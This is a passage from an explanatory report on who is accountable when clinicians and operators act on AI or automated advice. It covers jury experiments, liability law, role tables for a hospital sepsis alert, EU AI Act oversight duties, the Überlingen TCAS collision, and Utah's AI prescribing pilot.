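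The AI's support raised ratings by only 0.42 points in the later American sample, about a third as much. The newer study also included 248 German doctors, which matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31).

### Why AI sometimes raises blame and sometimes lowers it

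These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Tobia and colleagues compared doctors who followed AI advice with doctors who rejected it, and had no group without AI. Bernstein's team included such a group. Compared with that group, a radiologist who disagreed with the AI was judged much more harshly, and one who agreed with it slightly less harshly. In both experiments, the AI served as a second opinion on what a careful doctor would have done.

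In the driving and banking experiments, the AI was a partner, and the question was how to divide the blame. The human monitor who failed to correct the car had in effect agreed with it, but this did not excuse the monitor. One likely reason is that the monitor's job was to catch the machine's mistakes. Another is that anyone knows a car should not hit a pedestrian, whereas few jurors know the right dose of a chemotherapy drug. Nobody has properly separated these explanations. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), an experiment about a legal decision, changed the AI's function, the person's authority and the chance to intervene all at once, so it cannot show which mattered.

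Following the alert and the protocol might therefore give the doctor on the sepsis ward some protection. But a jury that learned about the failing heart might think any doctor should have asked about it, and would then treat the doctor more like the inattentive driver. A doctor who had rejected a correct alert would probably be in the worst position.

### The pressure to agree

Suppose an AI system reports bleeding on 100 brain scans where a radiologist sees none, and the AI is right about five. If the radiologist rejects all 100 reports, 95 of those decisions are correct, but each of the other five leaves a record of a doctor who overruled a correct warning. Accepting all 100 avoids those records but gives 95 patients a false diagnosis. Some of them may be stroke patients who then don't get a clot-dissolving drug because doctors fear making a bleed worse.

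Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Fear of a lawsuit pushes the radiologist to agree with the AI whichever error is more harmful, because if a false alarm causes harm, the AI's support for the decision is on record. Jurors also learn of a case only after the harm. The operator in Douer and Meyer's example was right to reject an alarm that had an 8% chance of being real, but a jury would hear mainly that the alarm was correct.

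Tobia and colleagues conclude that doctors have a legal incentive to accept standard advice from an AI. They regard this partly as good news, since legal scholars had worried that the law would deter doctors from using helpful tools. If the software is more accurate than the doctor, agreeing with it will often help the patient. But the hospital is also paying for a human check, and a doctor who agrees out of caution passes on the software's errors.

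No one knows how often this happens, because the experiments measured what jurors thought rather than what doctors did. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors calculate their legal risk case by case, and expect the pressure to come through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. Doctors certainly have a motive. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

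### Suing the supplier

A patient may be able to sue the company that made the software, which is often better placed than the doctor to correct it, but in practice the clinician is easier to hold liable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the field, finds that traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, and that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to prove what caused an error. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

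In the United States, product liability is mostly a matter of state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. The history of car safety suggests how much the answer can matter. Awad and Levine recount that before the 1960s, car manufacturers largely escaped liability for occupants' injuries because people blamed crashes on drivers' mistakes. Manufacturers began designing cars to protect people in a crash only after new laws required it. The researchers fear that juries will be similarly lenient towards the makers of automated cars, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. However, their result from the representative sample suggests that the leniency may be milder than they fear.

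The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but still has to establish that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, so a hospital's existing software may remain under the older rules.

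The sepsis patient could have difficulty on both points. The supplier would argue that its software worked as sold and that the hospital's IT department left out the cardiology notes. The patient's lawyers might reply that a safe product would have warned the ward that the heart data were missing, instead of producing a score as usual. If a court accepted that, it would still have to decide whether a warning would have stopped the doctor from ordering the fluid.

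## Assigning accountable roles

If the sepsis patient sued, a court would decide after the harm who should answer for it. The hospital could settle much of this before switching the alert on by assigning each duty to an accountable role, a named position that must answer for a stated part of a decision or system. Many hospitals apparently do not do this. Agyei (2026) writes in *Beyond the algorithm* that organisations do not always allocate responsibility for buying, validating, deploying, monitoring and correcting clinical AI, and do not consistently act on the allocations they make.

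### A procedure for assigning duties

A decision map shows who made each choice. To plan who should make future choices, an organisation can start with eight duties that come with almost any recommendation system.

- Buying: choosing the system and agreeing the contract.
- Validating: testing the system on the organisation's own cases before anyone relies on it.
- Setting thresholds: choosing when the system raises an alert, and reviewing that choice.
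- Approving use: deciding where staff may use the system and for what.
- Training: teaching operators what the system does and how it tends to fail.
- Deciding: accepting or rejecting each recommendation.
- Monitoring: finding out how often the system and its operators are wrong.
- Withdrawing: switching the system off, for an hour or for good.

The organisation then takes each duty through the same steps.

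1. Write the duty so that somebody could clearly fail to do it. "Oversee the alert" is too vague. "Review the threshold every six months and report to the medical director" is specific, and it also names the forum.
2. Give the duty to one post, with a deputy for when its holder is away. A post is better than a person's name, because people retire and change jobs.
3. Check that the holder has the authority, information and time to do it.
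4. If anything is missing, supply it, reduce the duty, or move the duty to a post that already has what it needs.
5. Repeat the check when the supplier updates the software or the organisation changes its staffing.

Organisations are most likely to skip the third step. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that assume an organisation chart proves they have assigned human oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not who has the password. Cockburn's *Accountability Is A Design Property* (2026) argues that a map of responsibilities should match who can technically change what. If the table names someone who can withdraw the alert, the simplest test is for that person to switch it off one Sunday night while a colleague watches.

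Organisations need to calculate how much time each role requires. A hospital that expects 10,000 sepsis alerts a year will get about 27 a day. If a nurse takes ten minutes to assess each one properly, the alerts will take about four and a half hours of nursing time a day. Unless a manager provides those hours, nurses will have to hurry or neglect other patients. Monitoring the alerts by reviewing one in 20, at 15 minutes each, takes another 125 hours a year.

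### The York method

Companies that build hazardous systems often have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A regulator or independent assessor reviews it. In *What’s my role*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) propose adding diagrams to safety cases to show who is responsible for what.

Project managers usually record responsibilities in a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues judge these charts inadequate for AI because they assign broad tasks such as "prepare a safety case", cannot represent the long supply chain behind a machine-learning system, and are little help in a dispute over liability.

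The York diagrams combine statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and each has its own symbol. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, and an asterisk marks those of an AI system. Another symbol stands for resources, such as a database or a warning. Arrows show who is responsible for an occurrence, who uses a resource, and who is subordinate to whom.

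Each arrow's label gives the type of responsibility: role, causal, legal or moral. The later version treats moral responsibility as answerability. People are answerable for something if others can reasonably ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on the reasons they give. An AI system's arrows can have only role or causal labels.

A team of clinicians, software engineers, and safety and legal experts first draws a diagram of the roles as planned. They start with the people and systems involved in daily use, then work back to the system's developers. The team then checks the diagram against a list of guidewords, a technique engineers use to imagine how a chemical plant might fail. The guidewords for tasks include *missing*, *duplicated*, *misassigned*, *overloaded*, *insufficient* and *late*. For each plausible failure, the team redraws the arrows to show who would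 have caused the harm, who would have to justify their conduct, and who might be liable.

On the sepsis ward, one occurrence would be the IT department sending patient notes to the software. Applying *missing* to it would prompt someone to ask what happens if the cardiology notes never arrive, and whose job it is to notice.

### The diabetes predictor

The team's clinical example is a tool they were developing to predict whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a related condition or event, such as a heart attack, within six months. A clinician consults it during an appointment as a second opinion and may disregard it.

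The tool learned from ordinary patient records, which covered less deprived patients much better than more deprived ones. Among records that included the relevant details, about 20 came from less deprived patients for every one from a more deprived patient. About 15% of the data was missing for the more deprived group, compared with about 5% for the others. Overall accuracy could easily hide the consequences, because at a ratio of 20 to 1, a tool that was right about every less deprived patient and wrong about every more deprived one would still be right about 95% of the time.

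Ryan and colleagues found nobody responsible for the gaps in the patient records. Clinical staff had kept the records to treat patients, and no one had a duty to collect data for training an AI system. No single clinician's missed entry could have made much difference either. The researchers therefore added the task of compensating for bias and assigned it to the developer, who has the skills to estimate missing values from the existing data.

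Two weaknesses remain after this repair. The developer can reduce the bias but not remove it, and the estimates may themselves draw mainly on less deprived patients, who make up most of the records. The clinician is also still last in the chain, so if the tool wrongly reports a low risk and the clinician agrees, the diagram shows the clinician as answerable for the treatment and possibly liable. Ryan and colleagues call someone in this position a "liability sink", a term close in meaning to Elish's "moral crumple zone".

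They argue that the diagram helps the clinician, who would now know to question predictions about deprived patients and could defend a decision to disagree. That is true only if somebody shows the clinician the warning from the safety case. Even then, the clinician would know that the tool does badly for a group, but not which predictions are wrong.

The method has had little testing. Experts' first reactions were encouraging, but the researchers say it still needs a formal study or a trial on a real safety case. The labels also depend on judgement. In 2023 the team labelled Uber as only a cause of the weak risk analysis before the Tempe crash, because its staff had been under pressure. In the later version, the company is labelled as answerable for that analysis. The guidewords seem more dependable than the labels, because a team can agree that a task has no owner without agreeing on a theory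 of moral responsibility.

### Pilots, reactor operators and clinical safety officers

Some hazardous jobs already come with formal duties. In the US, for example, the rules that make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft also give the pilot final authority over its operation. The pilot can refuse to take off, and in an emergency can depart from the rules as far as safety requires.

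A reactor operator in the United States holds a personal licence from the nuclear regulator, and only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, may work the reactor's controls. An operator who believes the reactor is unsafe can shut it down without a manager's permission. The role matches authority to responsibility unusually well, but operators also need the right information. At Three Mile Island, they had the authority to keep the pumps running but lacked the information to know that they should.

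England's National Health Service has a less powerful role, the clinical safety officer. The standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health software there, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* explains that both standards require such an officer, who must be a registered clinician. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's work may include running workshops to identify hazards, keeping a log of them, and judging the evidence that the organisation has reduced or accepted each risk.

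The clinical safety officer signs off the safety documents and can presumably refuse to, but 8fold Governance's *What is DCB0160* states that top management approves the safety case report. Safehand adds that top management remains accountable for clinical safety and that, contrary to a common belief, the officer is not personally accountable. That is fair if managers make the final decision, but in that case an officer's refusal to sign protects patients only if managers respect it.

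The standards have less legal force than the rules for pilots. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must currently "have regard to" them. Legal changes in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from software suppliers. The groups NHS England consulted wanted the standards to remain mandatory, with clearer consequences for ignoring them, and named AI governance as a gap. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

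Compliance is poor. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports on a study based on freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, 178 of which supplied data on 14,747 deployments of digital technology. More than 10,000 of these had no documented safety assurance, and the median organisation had fully assured only 25.6% of its technologies. In a later study, which BMJ Group summarises, researchers concluded that NHS organisations were "systematically failing to comply".

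Ignorance may be part of the reason. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) describes well-meaning clinicians who introduce software without understanding the safety requirements or their own legal responsibilities, and a safety officer cannot assess software without knowing it is in use.

The three roles also act at different times. A pilot or reactor operator refuses within seconds or minutes, while the hazard is developing. A safety officer is most useful weeks earlier, when refusing the software leaves patients no worse off than they were without it. A hospital that uses alert software needs someone who can refuse at each of these times.

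### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers, usually the companies that develop the systems, and deployers, usually the organisations that use them. Having a person approve each recommendation does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines, which say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

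The provider's duties of oversight are in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
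- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

Some of these measures may be ones that the provider describes and the deployer puts in place.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious enough risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A hospital can hardly suspend use unless someone there can switch the alert off.

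The deployer must also ensure that any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If an EU hospital's IT department left out the cardiology notes, the hospital might have broken its own duty, however well the supplier had tested the software.

Neither article explicitly requires that overseers have enough time to check. "Necessary support" could include such time, but a hospital might argue that training and a help line are enough. Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own staff, so the law does not provide a role table.

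A hospital can become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report notes that an organisation becomes the provider of another company's high-risk system when it puts its own name and trade mark on it, and the original supplier then stops being the provider in law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the supplier must usually still cooperate and disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes. A hospital that puts its logo on the alert could therefore take on a large share of the legal accountability for it.

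The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026.

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by then | Only after a significant change to their design |
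| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A sepsis alert that counts as a high-risk medical device therefore falls under the 2028 date. The exemption for existing systems covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one copy before August 2028 can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The 2030 deadline would still apply to a system intended for public authorities.

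Two other amendments affect oversight. The first requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission may then limit several of the provider's duties, including those in Article 14, but not the duties in Article 26. The second softened the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee a particular level. Once Article 26 applies, the people who oversee a high-risk system must still have the necessary training.

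### A role table for the sepsis alert

Suppose the hospital starts again and assigns every duty before it switches the alert back on. It might produce a table like this one.

| Duty | Accountable role | Authority | Information | Time | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Procurement director | Refuse a contract that withholds test results | Supplier's tests and known limits | Two weeks per contract | Chief executive |
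| Validating | Clinical safety officer | Fail the software, which blocks approval | The hospital's own past cases | One day a week until launch | Medical director |
| Supplying data | Head of IT | Block the launch if data is missing | Daily report on every data feed | One hour a week | Medical director |
| Setting thresholds | Lead sepsis consultant | Change the threshold after hearing the committee | Missed cases and false alarms at several thresholds | Half a day every three months | Medical director |
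| Approving use | Medical director | Refuse any ward with too few nurses | Safety officer's report and staffing figures | One meeting per ward | Hospital board |
| Training | Chief nurse | Bar untrained staff from handling alerts | List of known faults | Two paid hours per nurse each year | Hospital board |
| Assessing the patient | Patient's nurse | Disagree with the alert | Bedside findings and a list of data the software lacks | Ten minutes per alert | Ward manager |
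| Deciding on treatment | Doctor on duty | Refuse or change the treatment | Full record, including heart disease | Up to an hour | Senior consultant |
| Monitoring | Patient safety manager | Demand any record and call for withdrawal | Outcomes for patients with and without alerts | About 2.5 hours a week | Hospital board |
| Withdrawing | Senior doctor on call | Switch the alert off on one ward or all of them | Live fault reports | A few minutes, day or night | Medical director |

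The table has ten rows for two reasons. The hospital split "deciding" between the nurse and the doctor, who make different decisions, and it added the supply of data after its omission had contributed to a patient being harmed. The committee still discusses the threshold, but one consultant sets it and has to explain the decision.

The patient safety manager reports to the board because the medical director approved the alert and might not welcome evidence against it. For a similar reason, the person who bought the software does not validate it.

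The senior doctor who can turn off the alert must also be able to order more frequent bedside checks, because patients will still develop sepsis while it is off. Without that fallback, stopping the software would be risky, and people would hesitate to do it.

With this table in force, the head of IT would probably have seen that the cardiology notes were missing and delayed the launch. If the notes had disappeared later, the daily report should have shown it. Neither safeguard would have made the doctor ask about the patient's heart, but the table clearly assigns that job to the doctor.

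### Three faults in a worse table

A hospital could easily produce a table that looks just as complete but leaves a duty without an owner. Suppose its entry for data reads "IT supports the alert". The IT department keeps the servers running and believes it has done its duty, while nobody checks whether every type of record reaches the software. The guideword *missing* should expose this gap. Another way to find such gaps is to go through the decision map and check which row covers each choice.

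The threshold has two owners because "the sepsis consultant and the supplier will review it jointly". The consultant waits for the supplier to send figures, and the supplier waits for the consultant to report a problem. Both could truthfully tell an investigator that they expected the other to act. If they do both act, the consultant might lower the threshold to catch more infections while the supplier raises it to reduce false alarms. The hospital can fix this by writing separate duties for the supplier to send figures every three months and the consultant to decide what to do about them.

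In the last row, the ward manager is "responsible for safe use of the alert", but only the supplier's help desk can turn it off, and the desk closes at six on Friday evening. Just after that, a faulty update multiplies the number of alerts by ten. By nine on Monday morning, the wards have received about 700, and the manager has only been able to ask nurses to keep up. The manager is in a double bind, with responsibility but no authority. The supplier may have built a working stop button, as Article 14 requires, but the hospital has not given the manager access to it.

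A reader who checked only whether every row contained a name would notice none of these faults except perhaps the second.

### One owner or several?

The argument for a single owner is mostly practical. A regulator or a patient's family knows whom to question, and nobody can assume that a colleague is doing the work. Having a single owner also reduces the problem of many hands, because before anything goes wrong the organisation has recorded who should answer for each contribution.

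A named owner can become a scapegoat. A hospital that makes its safety officer the owner of every duty could dismiss the officer after an accident without changing the staffing, the contract or the threshold. Owners who expect this will either refuse the role or protect themselves with paperwork. The York team's idea of answerability helps because it obliges owners to explain themselves without presuming they are to blame. It fits a just culture, a policy that protects people from punishment for honest errors but not for recklessness or intent to harm.

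Some duties are also hard to divide. Ryan and colleagues treat building a good safety culture as an obligation of the whole company. The self-regulating teams of miners that Trist described shared accountability successfully, but each team controlled its whole task. The nurse, the consultant and the supplier's engineers do not have that control.

The AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control. The two people share the check, but each has to make a judgement that a forum could question. "Jointly review" in the faulty sepsis table did not require individual judgements.

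No study seems to have compared hospitals that make one named person accountable with hospitals that share accountability. The NHS figures suggest that requiring a named officer is not enough to get the work done, but they don't show whether sharing the duty would have worked better. On the aircraft carriers, accountability was separate from the authority to intervene. Any sailor on the flight deck could halt flight operations, but the commanding officer still expected to answer for the result.

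A hospital can do the same by naming one owner for each duty and letting many people report problems. Any nurse could ask the senior doctor on call to switch off the alert, and the doctor would be accountable for the decision whether or not they agreed. The board would be accountable for the table itself, including any row that assigned someone a duty without the means to carry it out.

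## Setting rules for when authority passes between person and machine

The hospital's role table gives the senior doctor on call the authority to switch off the sepsis alert, but it doesn't specify when the doctor should do so or how the alert comes back into use. An organisation can settle this in advance with a transfer rule that sets out what triggers the change, who must be told, who is accountable for decisions in the meantime, and how authority returns. One of the clearest examples is aviation's rule for when software warns pilots of a possible collision.

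### The Überlingen collision

The onboard Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) monitors nearby aircraft. It first issues a traffic advisory so the crew can look out for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that the manoeuvres complement each other (International Civil Aviation Organization, 2022).

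On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed near the German town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The table follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, and gives times in UTC.

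| Time | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | The instructor, who is in command, tells the pilot flying to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes speaking | The pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | | The captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
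| 21:34:59 | | The copilot points out the "climb" advisory; the instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:02 | | The pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction to descend | The instructor acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:05 | | The pilot pushes the nose down again | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | | The crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
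| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; the copilot points this out too | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died, most of them Russian schoolchildren, according to Swissinfo.

The Tupolev's crew were already following the controller's instruction when TCAS issued a conflicting advisory. The pilot seems to have hesitated for a moment, and then the controller, who had heard nothing about the advisories, repeated his instruction. He also said the other aircraft was on the right, when it was on the left. The copilot, who twice drew attention to the advisory, was sitting behind the pilots and had no official function on that flight.

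Both aircraft lost about 1,100 feet in the last half minute. By 21:35:10 the Boeing was descending at 1,500 feet a minute, fast enough to pass several hundred feet beneath the Tupolev if the Tupolev had stayed level. Following either the controller or TCAS might have worked if both crews had followed the same one, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. Both of the Tupolev's pilots had taken TCAS training in 2000, but BFU found the regulations and operating instructions they had to apply incomplete, inconsistent and in places contradictory. It also blamed the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide, whose managers had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved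 in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes Skyguide as the party BFU criticised most widely.

### The rule for pilots and controllers

The rule now in force removes the choice that the Tupolev's crew faced. The trigger is a resolution advisory and nothing less. A crew that has received only a traffic advisory must keep following the controller's instructions, according to the *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016). (ACAS is the general name for systems such as TCAS.)

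The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the rule, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless that would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. They must tell the controller about the advisory as soon as their workload allows, and the controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

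Once the aircraft leaves its cleared path to follow the advisory, or the pilot reports the advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from any others the manoeuvre directly affects. *ACAS*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, quotes the same provision from ICAO's international procedures.

Authority returns to the controller through an acknowledged exchange, so both sides know when the controller is in charge again. The controller becomes responsible on acknowledging the pilots' report that they have returned to their clearance. If the aircraft is still on its way back, the controller can instead issue a new clearance, which the crew must acknowledge.

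At the start of the transfer, the controller's responsibility can lapse before the controller knows it. If the rule had applied at Überlingen, it would have suspended the controller's duty to separate the two aircraft when the Boeing began its descent at 21:34:58. He would not have heard about the descent until 21:35:19. In those 21 seconds he could have repeated his instruction to the Tupolev, as he did at 21:35:03, without breaking any rule. The Tupolev's crew would have had to ignore him. The rule can work even when the controller doesn't know what is happening, because the pilots' duty doesn't depend on what he says.

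The legal services of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, and DFS, Germany's air traffic control company, examined what this suspension means in court. According to the two organisations' *TCAS RA Display to Controllers*, the legal services consider "responsible" to have a legal as well as an operational meaning here. They reason that a controller is liable because pilots rely on the controller's instructions, and pilots who are following TCAS no longer do.

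The lawyers also found the wording unclear about which other aircraft it covers. An aircraft following an advisory might climb into the path of a third aircraft whose own TCAS has not yet issued one. On one reading, the controller would no longer be responsible for separating the third aircraft either, although its crew may be relying on the controller to do so. The lawyers proposed limiting the suspension to aircraft that have received an advisory, and starting it when the controller is "informed of an RA", wording that would still work if the aircraft sent the information automatically.

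### The Japanese controllers

Seventeen months before Überlingen, another crew had put a controller's instruction ahead of TCAS. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, nearly collided off the Japanese coast. Controllers had mixed up the flight numbers and given an instruction to the wrong aircraft. TCAS then issued coordinated advisories, but only the DC-10's crew followed theirs. The 747's crew avoided a collision with a manoeuvre so violent that it injured 100 people, nine of them seriously. According to SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, Japan's accident investigators attributed the incident mainly to the controllers' mistake and the 747 captain's decision to follow the controller instead of TCAS.

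Prosecutors charged two controllers with professional negligence. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2006, finding that they could not have foreseen the accident and that the mistaken flight numbers had not caused it, according to The Japan Times' *Controllers acquitted in 01 near miss* (2006). A higher court reversed the verdict in 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by four to one in October 2010. The controllers received suspended sentences of 12 and 18 months, but both lost their jobs. The Japan Times' *Air traffic controllers guilty verdicts final* (2010) describes them as the first controllers held criminally responsible for a near collision.

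Even the Supreme Court's majority thought the controllers should not bear sole responsibility, according to The Japan Times' *Making the skies safe for air travel* (2010). The international federation of controllers' associations objected that the prosecution went against just culture and the principle that courts should not use evidence from safety investigations to convict people. FlightGlobal reported the federation's concern that people would be less willing to cooperate with investigators.

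The present rule might not have protected the two controllers, because it suspends a controller's duty only from the moment of the advisory, and their mistake came earlier and helped to create the conflict. A transfer rule can protect people from blame for what happens while someone or something else has authority, but they remain responsible for whatever they did to make the transfer necessary. Organisations should tell their staff this. The present rule would, however, have made the captain's duty much clearer, and a court would have had to consider why he did not follow the advisory.

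### Why obedience works for TCAS

Requiring pilots to obey TCAS makes sense, even though many of the earlier examples involve people trusting software too much. The system has one narrow task, keeping aircraft apart by changing their vertical paths, so engineers can test it against the kinds of encounter it is likely to meet. It also has better information for this task than the controller. According to SKYbrary, its altitude data are more accurate than radar, and it reassesses the strength of its advisory every second.

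The person deciding also has very little time. At Überlingen, 36 seconds separated the resolution advisories from the collision, and the Tupolev's crew used several of them discussing which instruction to follow. Someone who has to weigh the controller's instruction against the machine's may reach the right answer too late.

Coordination is another reason, and perhaps the strongest. "Descend" was safe advice for the Boeing only if the Tupolev climbed or at least stayed at its altitude. A skilled pilot who overrides an advisory for a good reason can therefore make another crew's correct manoeuvre dangerous. This is unusual. For example, a doctor who rejects a sepsis alert does not make the treatment of a patient on another ward unsafe.

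By contrast, a general AI adviser, such as a language model that a doctor can ask about any patient, has an open-ended task, so no test can cover more than a small part of what doctors will ask. It may not have the patient's full record. It has no equivalent of a collision-avoidance system's resolution advisory, a distinct signal that its advice should now prevail over the doctor's judgement. Two doctors treating the same patient might consult it separately and get conflicting plans, since nothing coordinates the answers. The doctor also usually has at least a few minutes to check the advice, so there is less to gain from requiring obedience.

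Urgency alone does not justify obeying a machine. The hypothetical air traffic software that gave a controller eight seconds to respond was dealing with an emergency, but it had no record of a clearance that a neighbouring controller had just given. An organisation that wants to copy the TCAS rule has to show that its own system is narrow in scope, well tested and supplied with the relevant information, as well as fast.

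### Approval, veto and later review

Where obedience is not justified, an organisation can still choose how closely a person controls each action. The person can approve it beforehand, veto it while it is under way, or review it afterwards. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the person is busy, absent or unsure.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What makes it work | Main weakness |
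|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The machine waits | Time to examine each case | Delay, and approval out of habit |
| Veto during action | The machine goes ahead | Time to notice a bad action and a safe way to stop it | A missed warning counts as consent |
| Review afterwards | The machine has already acted | Complete records and harm that someone can still undo | The review comes too late for some people |

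If an operator in an electricity control room leaves the desk for ten minutes, actions that need the operator's approval have to wait, but those the operator can only veto still go ahead. The Tempe safety driver essentially had only a veto, which is one reason the job depended so heavily on constant attention.

A person's accountability also depends on whether they approve the machine's actions, can veto them, or review them afterwards. Someone who approves an action can fairly be required to justify it if they had time to examine it. Someone with a veto is accountable for failing to stop an action that an attentive person would have stopped. A reviewer is accountable for finding and reporting mistakes, but whoever allowed the machine to act alone bears most of the responsibility for the action itself.

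The choice between approval beforehand and review afterwards should depend heavily on how easily someone can undo the harm. The doctor on the sepsis ward cannot easily remove a large volume of fluid once a patient has received it, so approval beforehand makes sense, even if it causes some delay. Review afterwards is easier to defend for a skin cream that a patient can stop using the next day.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

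A skin-cream programme in Utah moves from approval to later review in planned stages. In October 2026, the state began a year-long pilot in which software from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions after the software has made them, and after that they check a weekly sample. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, which could put the last change at the 600th.)

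The task is narrow, though less so than that of TCAS. The software treats only adults, excludes severe acne, and chooses from treatments that people have approved in advance, none of which is a pill. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is a weak measure of quality, but it helps estimate how many prescriptions reviewers might dispute. If clinicians would disagree with 4%, they would dispute 4 of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, and a physician could change those before anybody used them. They would also dispute 16 of the next 400, but the daily review would find those only after the software had issued them.

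In the last stage, most disagreements would go unnoticed. Suppose the software prescribes for 200 patients a week and a physician checks 20 of the prescriptions. Clinicians would disagree with about eight of the 200, and on average the physician would see fewer than one of those eight. Sampling can show whether the software is getting worse, but it protects few individual patients.

The stages, as reported, change with the number of patients. A count is easy to verify but does not measure how well treatment went, and 100 patients may be too few to uncover a rare harm. An organisation copying the scheme should also require the software to meet an error limit before loosening review, and decide what would tighten review again, such as a software update or a cluster of complaints.

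The state's contract with the company is clearer about who is accountable in the meantime. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla Health "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. The company's terms of use may not disclaim legal liability for harm that results from the software's outputs. Changing the safety protocol requires a written amendment signed by all parties. The state says that it is relaxing certain rules and not endorsing the technology.

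One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also Nolla Health's chief medical adviser, so at least one reviewer has an interest in the software's success, although the agreement also provides for data to go to the state and outside auditors. Utah can waive only its own laws, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs federal permission. If it is, the state may have handed over authority it did not fully hold.

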